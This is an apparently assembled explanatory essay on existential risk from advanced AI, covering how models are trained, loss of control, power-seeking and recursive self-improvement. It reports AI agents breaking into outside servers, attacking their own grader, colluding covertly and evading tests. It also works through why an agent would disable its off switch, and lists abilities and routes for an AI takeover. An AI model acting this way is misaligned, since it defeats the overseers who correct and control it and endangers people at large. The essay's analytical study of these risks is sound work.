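# Existential risks from next-generation AI systems, and why they are hard to foresee

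## Next-generation AI systems and the dangers people attach to them

Next-generation AI systems are systems clearly more capable than the best in use today, whether a company is training them now, plans to, or only expects to. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, think these systems carry both existential and catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of national or global harm from which people could still recover. A good number of those who see these risks add that nobody can fully know the dangers until the systems exist. Other researchers and writers consider the fears exaggerated, or a distraction from harm that AI already does.

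*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines a risk from AI as existential if its moral significance equals or exceeds that of human extinction. Extinction is easy to define, but outcomes of comparable moral significance are harder to specify. The critic Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds such wording grimly funny and asks what could be *similarly* bad. The usual answer is a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, for instance under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Whether that is as bad as extinction is a moral question that experiments on AI systems can't settle.

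### How developers make a large model

The leading systems are built around a large neural network, a program in which layers of simple units ("neurons") pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a leading model has many billions of them. An algorithm sets these weights by correcting the network's mistakes on a vast number of examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

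Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather text and other material from across the internet and filter it. For text, the model learns to predict the next word (or, more precisely, the next fragment of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next batch of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model has to learn some chemistry to get good at predicting the next word of a chemistry paper, so the "base model" that pretraining produces contains a great deal of knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular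 task.

Developers then shape the base model in post-training. They may train it on worked examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. This training has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's confidence in the method to results from mid-2023. He recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

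The last step turns the model into an agent. Developers connect it to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, then run it in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and plans again. The user types in a goal, and often no person approves the steps the agent takes toward it.

Engineers choose the data, the size of the network, the scoring rule and when to stop training, but they do not choose the resulting behaviour, which can differ badly from what they intended. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, describes an AI that researchers trained on a boat-racing game with points as the reward. It learned to circle and collect points and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The circling was a by-product of a scoring rule that was short and that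 anyone could read. Engineers can read a large model's weights only as billions of numbers, and Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Developers therefore test the model, adjust the training if they dislike the results, and repeat until they are satisfied. A behaviour that no test brings out can remain in the model.

### What the strongest systems do in late 2026

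In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not yet carry out projects of several days alone or solve mathematical problems that need new insight. By September, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Agents now do much of the routine research work inside OpenAI, but according to Fortune (2026), people still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A next-generation system would need less of that help and could do harder tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the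 AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest description of where this might lead. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. His description comes close to superintelligence, a stronger term for AI that does far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

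### Three ways of not knowing a danger

Benthall uses a formula from ordinary risk analysis in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Hazard is the probability of the harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event could affect, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. For an AI catastrophe, the exposure could be everyone alive, but Benthall complains that the hazard is specified only as "AI". An engineer inspecting a dam can name the part that might fail and the water level at which it would fail, but nobody can be that specific about a model that does not exist yet.

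A hidden hazard is a danger whose existence, form or trigger point nobody knows until it does harm. As with a landmine, every step feels safe until one sets it off. People can be ignorant of such a hazard in different ways.

Sometimes people know what the danger is but not how capable a model must be to pose it. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Better measurement might identify the level of ability at which that danger becomes real.

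In other cases, people foresee the kind of danger but not the form it will take. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, gave a similar warning within the decade (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. No one could have inferred those details from Turing's prediction. They matter because a safeguard designed to detect one misbehaving program could well miss a group of them.

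Some dangers fall into categories nobody has thought of. Nobody can give an example from AI, because a danger that can be named has already been thought of, but older technologies provide some. The Center for AI Safety points to chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans in the belief that they were safe. Scientists later found that they destroy the ozone layer. The Center concludes that new technology should be introduced cautiously and tested for longer. More tests would have helped with these gases only if someone had thought to look at the upper atmosphere. A cautious rollout is more useful because it limits how much of a technology is in use by the time someone looks in the right place. Amodei concedes in the January essay that there may be risks he has not considered.

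### The dangers on published lists

Four families of danger keep coming back in the lists that researchers and companies publish.

Loss of control is the most discussed danger. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Most scenarios begin with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The intrusion at Hugging Face fell well short of loss of control, since people could still halt the work, and OpenAI did pause some of it. But Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

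Misuse for weapons does not require a misaligned model. A person or small group could make a pathogen or attack computer networks with the help of a model that follows their instructions.

Concentrated power is the danger that a government or company could use AI for surveillance, propaganda or autonomous weapons, and so gain control over people that once required the cooperation of many others.

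One danger is that people gradually lose influence without anyone being to blame. AI takes over the work that gave them a say in their economy and institutions, through decisions that are each sensible, until they depend on systems they no longer direct. Job losses are the part of this that gets news coverage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as expecting AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

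Three of the best-known lists cut up this ground differently.

| Danger | Center for AI Safety | Amodei, January 2026 | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "Rogue AIs" | Autonomy risks | Loss of control, under malfunctions |
| Misuse for weapons | Under malicious use | Misuse by small actors | Cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, under malicious use |
| Concentrated power | Under malicious use | Misuse by large actors | No section of its own |
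| Gradual erosion | Under the "AI race" | Economic disruption and indirect effects | Labour markets and human autonomy, under systemic risks |

Amodei sorts the dangers mainly by who does the harm: the AI itself, a small group, or a powerful state. Bengio and colleagues sort them by whether anyone intends the harm. The Center for AI Safety mixes dangers with their causes. Two of its four headings, the AI race and "organisational risks" such as leaks and careless safety work, are conditions that make other dangers worse. Including them shows that the size of a risk depends on how people behave, which the other schemes can hide. Amodei makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

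The overlap between the lists should count for less than three independent findings would, because Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, informally reviewed the international report, and Anthropic was among its industry reviewers. The evidence behind the entries is uneven. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for dangers from future abilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The lists also omit any dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

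### The warnings of September 2026

These ideas had circulated among specialists for years before they reached a mass audience in one week of September 2026. On Sunday the 6th, OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That Tuesday, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above one in ten. Axios also quotes Hubinger admitting that the company does not yet have a plan for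 aligning superintelligence. That Saturday, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. Other companies had similar but milder incidents. ABC News reports that three Anthropic models hacked into three outside organisations during testing and that Meta also disclosed an incident. However, some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

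Prominent critics were unmoved, though their reasons are not all consistent. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head proposed slowing it. Suspicion of motives is reasonable, but it bears more on whom to trust with the remedy than on whether the danger exists. It also fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

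In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears AI itself. His view rejects one family of danger and keeps two others. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that more urgent harms should come first because researchers have limited resources. It also cited evidence that progress had slowed. That premise has not held up, but the argument about priorities doesn't depend on it. Benthall's complaint that the hazard goes unnamed is the hardest to dismiss, because answering it requires a step-by-step account of how a disaster would happen.

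## How an AI system could escape human control and cause a disaster

In the usual account of how people could lose control of AI, training rewards a system for succeeding at its tasks, but the system can succeed while pursuing aims that nobody intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a system able to overpower people might do so, even without hostility toward them. Having an aim in this sense doesn't require feelings. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, and a good chess program meets that standard.

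The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the name "Problem of Power-Seeking" for the concern that advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways if certain assumptions hold. Most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

In September 2026, an OpenAI researcher and early developer of the proof-checking program Lean reduced the argument to two premises in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The first, an empirical claim, is that models and swarms of models develop unintended goals as a result of training and often do extreme things to achieve them. The second, a logical claim, is that being able to overpower humanity would open up many new and undesirable ways of achieving those goals. The researcher concludes that nobody should be confident that a powerful model would stay within the intended bounds once it recognised that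 people no longer constrained it. This conclusion follows, but the second premise is close to true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first. The researcher also predicts extinction, which requires further steps beyond showing that we can't be confident a model will behave well.

### How training could produce unintended aims

Training strengthens whatever in the network raises the score. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on its customers' ratings of the model. The model might come to aim at good service, at high ratings, or at long friendly conversations, which happened to earn high ratings during training. Any of these aims could produce the same behaviour, and so the same score. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, argues more generally that developers will by default get goals they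 did not intend, because behaviour leaves many details of a system's goals open.

Researchers divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing the right target. A company that wants good service but rewards its model for high ratings fails at this. Inner alignment means getting the model to pursue the chosen target. It fails if the model ends up pursuing long conversations instead of high ratings. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem because developers have no method for giving a model a particular aim or for verifying that the model has it.

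MIRI's researchers compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured humans purely for leaving descendants. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy is loose because machine learning, as MIRI grants, is much less random than natural selection, and because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a half-trained model and change the training if they dislike what they see.

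Real models provide evidence for this link, including reward hacking and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the intrusion. The OpenAI researcher was most struck by the agents' self-sacrifice. The researcher accepts that basic precautions could have prevented the attack, but argues that even someone who knew about every security mistake would not have predicted this behaviour. On this reading, the agents had picked up tendencies that were merely correlated with reward in training. A single incident can't show how common or durable such tendencies are.

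### Whether trained models have lasting aims

A sceptic can accept all of that and still doubt that models have aims they would pursue for years, as the argument requires. A language model mostly follows its prompt, so two copies of the same model can take opposite sides in a negotiation. A model's weights also stay fixed after training, so it learns only superficially from later experience.

MIRI's argument starts from the fact that customers pay for AI systems that can finish long projects. Such projects run into obstacles, so a system has to anticipate them, find ways around them and keep trying. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, constantly changes its tactics but never stops trying to win. People who said ChatGPT did not seem to have goals also tended to say it was bad at long projects, and MIRI thinks these two observations are connected. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model,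 planned more than its predecessors and was also more tenacious.

This is a good argument that capable agents will persist at a task, but a weaker one that they will carry an aim of their own from one task to the next. Stockfish keeps trying to win at chess but does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program, because its search covers only chess moves. A general-purpose agent knows about computers, companies and its own circumstances, so that limit offers no protection. It still might not bring one aim to everything it does, and the case that it would rests mostly on theoretical reasoning. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* says only that "coherence arguments" may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will tend to become more so. The rough idea is that a system with conflicting aims keeps undoing its own work.

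### Barak's case that failures stay bounded

The failures that models actually show are some evidence against hidden aims, as Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in July 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) observes that when a model fails at some task X, the failure usually has something to do with X. The model may follow the letter of the instructions but miss the point, or it may break limits any sensible person would have respected to finish the task. It generally doesn't pretend to work on X while pursuing an unrelated goal Z. Barak calls this pattern "bounded misalignment".

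If he is right, developers can use models to watch other models. If three monitors each miss one failure in five, and they miss failures independently, all three will miss the same failure less than once in a hundred times. But if the monitors share a hidden aim with the model they are watching, adding more of them achieves nothing. Bounded misalignment would also let developers use monitors more capable than the model being watched, because developers would have no special reason to distrust the stronger model.

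Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, does not think that models behave this way merely because they are too weak to scheme. An OpenAI model had recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could evidently make and carry out long plans. Some people reply that models already scheme well enough to escape notice. Barak grants that scheming is hard to test for, and he wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch it while the models are still bad at it. He fears that it may almost be too late for this, because models increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

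The Hugging Face incident fits Barak's description in one respect, because the agents were still trying to get a good result on the task when they attacked their grader. Their covert cooperation fits less well with his plan for monitoring, which depends on models with different instructions not colluding. But the agents were not acting as monitors, so the incident doesn't refute him.

Barak does not precisely define bounded misalignment, try to prove that it is the dominant kind, or claim that it will last. He also thinks that bounded failures could do extreme harm where the stakes are high, especially when models help to build their successors. He pictures the amount of misalignment as following a differential equation, and doubts that it will stay exactly constant. If each generation of models had 10 per cent more misalignment than the one before, twenty generations would multiply it almost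 sevenfold; if each had 10 per cent less, about an eighth would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but considers the matter open.

### Why intelligence does not guarantee good aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to see that its aims are bad and drop them. His orthogonality thesis, defined in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

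Bostrom argues that an AI system could be superb at planning while lacking whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, if there are any. He is answering the objection that moral truths exist and that anyone who really understood them would feel bound to act on them. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Perhaps that is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

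The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so experiments on today's models can't do much to confirm or refute it. It also leaves open which aims are likely. Bostrom thought a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That was more persuasive in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing a goal into a machine, than it is now, when models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and know a good deal about human values. MIRI replies that a system can give exactly the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having those values.

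### Why many different aims favour survival and resources

The next step in the argument is that people can predict something about a system's behaviour without knowing its aims. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something,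 such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

In an invented example, an agent's project has a 90 per cent chance of success if the agent keeps running and a 20 per cent chance if people switch it off, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they will. The project's overall chance of success is then 83 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). Disabling the off switch would raise it to 90 per cent, which gives the agent a reason to do so whatever the project is, even if the agent has no wish to survive.

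If people always turn the agent off when they catch it tampering with the switch, tampering benefits the agent only if its chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. A weak agent would therefore leave the switch alone and look entirely cooperative. If it became capable enough to bring that chance below 10 per cent, it would tamper, even though its aim had not changed. Bostrom likewise warns that a system that calculates digits of pi might cooperate only for as long as cooperation produced the most digits.

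Most tasks, such as booking a flight, require few resources, but Bostrom argues that an agent with a modest goal could still seek more. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them repeatedly, since each check makes success slightly more certain. This argument holds only if the agent maximizes its probability of success and using extra resources has no downside for it. An agent that accepted a "good enough" chance of success would stop after making the paperclips.

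Popular versions of Bostrom's argument tend to omit his other qualifications. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without the right technology. An agent facing powerful rivals has strategic reasons to behave quite differently, and he says nobody fully understands what those reasons would lead it to do.

The evidence from real models is thinner for power-seeking than for unintended aims. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the July 2026 break-ins, in which the two companies' models took access that nobody had given them. But taking over some servers during a task is much narrower than seeking power in general. MIRI would add that developers can't simply remove the tendency, because people would call the same behaviour power-seeking in one setting and "good hustle" in another.

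### What a system would need in order to overpower people

Motive is harmless without means. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has tried to say what means would be enough. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that a superintelligent system could kill everyone with only four kinds of ability. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them:

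- hacking, to take over computers and move between them;
- persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf;
- concealing its thoughts from people;
- planning and coordination among many agents, which multiplies what each can do.

Irving considers these very close to abilities that AI companies train for on purpose.

None of these four abilities is physical, so a system that had them would need people to handle materials for it, at least at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe how that might happen in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. In their scenario, the AI hires people who don't know about each other for small jobs that don't raise suspicion, until it has its own supply chains and factories.

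Hacking and coordination both appeared in the July incidents, and Irving says that concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models. So models have these abilities to some degree. It is unclear whether they would be enough against defenders who know they are under attack and have AI of their own. Soares agreed on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a model trying to escape in a laboratory was nowhere near succeeding.

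Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but he also explains how a gap in intelligence could upset such expectations. In standard game theory, each player has a fixed set of moves that both sides know. A far more intelligent player could predict the opponent's strategy and use moves that the opponent doesn't know exist. Barak reasons that if intelligence grows with computing power, well-meaning people who hold most of the computers and use them wisely should usually win. This argument is reassuring about human attackers, but much less so if the misaligned system runs on the defenders' computers.

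MIRI thinks the contest would not be close. Its researchers ask people to imagine, as a *minimum*, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, or about two hundred years of thinking every week. They base this speed on the fact that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The inference is shaky, because a large network needs a vast number of transistor operations for each step of reasoning. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed is at least a hundred times lower.

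Experiments also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI admits this, and compares it to a car that goes a hundred times faster but still gets stuck in traffic. But the builders of space probes need few tests because they plan carefully and run simulations, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat every project that way. A superintelligence might also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments much faster than human-scale equipment. All of this is conjecture about systems that do not exist. The July incidents provide some evidence about how a takeover might begin, but almost none about its final steps.

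### Why power over people might mean their deaths

A system could control people without killing them, as humans do with many weaker species. MIRI gives three reasons to expect worse. First, an AI could find other uses for the air, water, food and sunlight that people need. Second, people could build another superintelligence with different goals, which would give the first a reason not to spare them. Third, even an AI that had nothing to fear from people might expand its machinery so fast that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. The OpenAI researcher's best guess is also runaway industrialisation, on the grounds that developers build these systems to manage massive engineering projects. None of these outcomes requires the AI to bear people any malice.

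Some optimists use David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to argue that a more capable AI would still trade with people. Suppose an AI is a thousand times better than people at research but only twice as good at cleaning solar panels. It does best by concentrating on research and paying people to clean the panels. MIRI replies that the law fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other than by trading. When cars replaced horses, people turned the surplus horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because Ricardo's reasoning assumes that both sides keep what they own.

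But people still keep horses because they are fond of them. Humanity's fate would then depend on whether training leaves an AI with at least a little concern for people. MIRI doubts that it will, arguing that most of the goals a superintelligence might have, and most of the worlds it might try to create, leave no room for human life. AI Impacts also thinks that goals that are both useful and not as bad as extinction look hard to find. Some goals would very tightly limit a system's behaviour, but such a system would probably not be worth much.

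However, counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate probability, because training does not pick goals at random. It begins with a huge quantity of human writing, which may favour some goals that include people. Whether it does is an empirical question, and nobody has been able to observe what a model does when it really could overpower everyone. This link in the argument has the least evidence. The wider argument can still hold without it, since a permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived.

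### Sudden and gradual takeovers

Two well-known scenarios combine these links into a story. In Barak's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI named Sable develops a desire to escape and manipulates its own training to reinforce that desire. It smuggles copies of itself out of the company, then creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources, which it uses to become more intelligent. It then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology that leave the Earth uninhabitable.

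The other scenario is *AI 2027*, a forecast co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo. In an interview with him, the columnist Ross Douthat summarized it as suggesting that a "machine god" might bring utopia or threaten to kill everyone. In the version that ends badly, a company builds a series of models, each of which helps build and align the next. Each model is more powerful than the last and potentially less trustworthy. Eventually Agent 4, which is badly misaligned, deceives its makers and ensures that Agent 5 is even more misaligned.

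Barak finds this much more realistic than Sable, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of systems inside believable companies and security agencies. He can't rule it out, though he now considers it less likely than he once did and expects to see warning signs along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, all else equal, a plan that takes a week offers fewer chances for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. They add that the prospect of a rival superintelligence could push a young AI to act too early, and its attempt might fail where people could see it.

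People would have more time to learn about dangerous AI systems if capabilities improved gradually than if they jumped suddenly. When MIRI's essay *The Problem* was posted on the forum LessWrong, critics objected that it relied on an unstated assumption of a sudden jump. One of them disputed the claim that AI vastly outperforms humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Chess, mathematics and writing code are counterexamples, and a defender of the essay conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". If systems of roughly human ability existed for some years before much stronger ones, people could study them and use them for safety work. The critic thought that three years with such systems would make a takeover about a third as likely.

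A defender answered with an analogy. A city raises a baby dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Even if the citizens have ten years with it instead of a day, what they learn while it is weak has to work on the first try once it is strong. The critic granted that the two situations differ but asked why the difference should be fatal, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic wanted an explanation of what in the new conditions would make the old lessons fail.

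The two sides came closest to agreement on one possible answer, that a system might already be working against its overseers while it is weak. Overseers could then learn little from its good behaviour, because it would have reason to behave well until it could win. The writer Holden Karnofsky compares the danger to a coup in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, and thinks warning signs may be few for much the same reason. If the system is not working against anyone, ordinary testing should catch many problems. The dispute about speed therefore depends on Barak's question of whether misalignment stays bounded.

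People who expect gradual AI progress can still be pessimistic. A takeover that comes in stages can happen quickly if each stage is short. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He accepted that alignment must work on the first critical try, but thought that earlier experiments and failures could teach researchers something about it. In September 2026, however, he said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

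## How AI that does AI research could shorten the time to react

The main reason to think a gradual takeover could still be quick is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

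### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles out

AI improves partly because companies buy more chips and partly because researchers find better software, including training methods and network designs. More efficient software takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, because of better algorithms, training a model to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 took one seven-hundredth as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every nine months, and people did nearly all the research for most of those years.

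If AI does the research, better software means more research, but the remaining problems also get harder. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use r for the returns to software research, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research done per month. Each time efficiency doubles, the total research to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Because the AI also does that research twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

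If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.2, the next two take about 10.7 and 9.5 months. If r is 0.7, they take about 16 and 22 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. When r is just above 1, the effect is milder at first than the word "explosion" suggests. After five years, an r of 1.2 has produced nearly seven doublings, compared with five at r = 1. But the doublings keep getting shorter, and according to the formula, infinitely many would fit into a little over nine years, so some factor it leaves out must slow them before then.

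The most important omission is computing power, because researchers need a lot of chips to test their ideas. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling only the labour raises output by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). If the supply of chips stays fixed, r now has to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. With r at 1.2, the loop would slow down instead of speeding up as before, and a first doubling of 12 months would be followed by one of about 15 months and then one of 19.

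In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) take seriously both this problem and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. They still conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. One reason, according to a summary of the paper, is that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps only if small experiments remain a good guide to what works in large models.

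Progress has other limits, since a million copies of an AI researcher may duplicate each other's work and software can become only so efficient. More chips would ease the shortage of computing power. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes separate feedback loops through better chip technology and greater chip production. Those loops depend on factories, so they should run more slowly than the software loop.

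Nobody knows the value of r well. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to settle it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how much AI research productivity rises with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They calculated that each point must raise productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Reports from engineers implied about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, though that figure had been rising.

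*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is above 1 when each infected person infects more than one other. Here the number is above 1 when an improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger one in the next. Fast progress by itself doesn't show whether the number is above 1. In this model, a company could pass 1 before its progress visibly accelerated, or progress very fast while staying below 1, for example because it had hired excellent researchers.

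### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI doing AI research inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

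The published case is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to METR, either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

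METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though they were substantially uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Training methods are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can produce such acceleration even if people do all the research.

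Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI is the main cause of the acceleration, because they can't check the most important evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. They add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it doesn't amount to proof.

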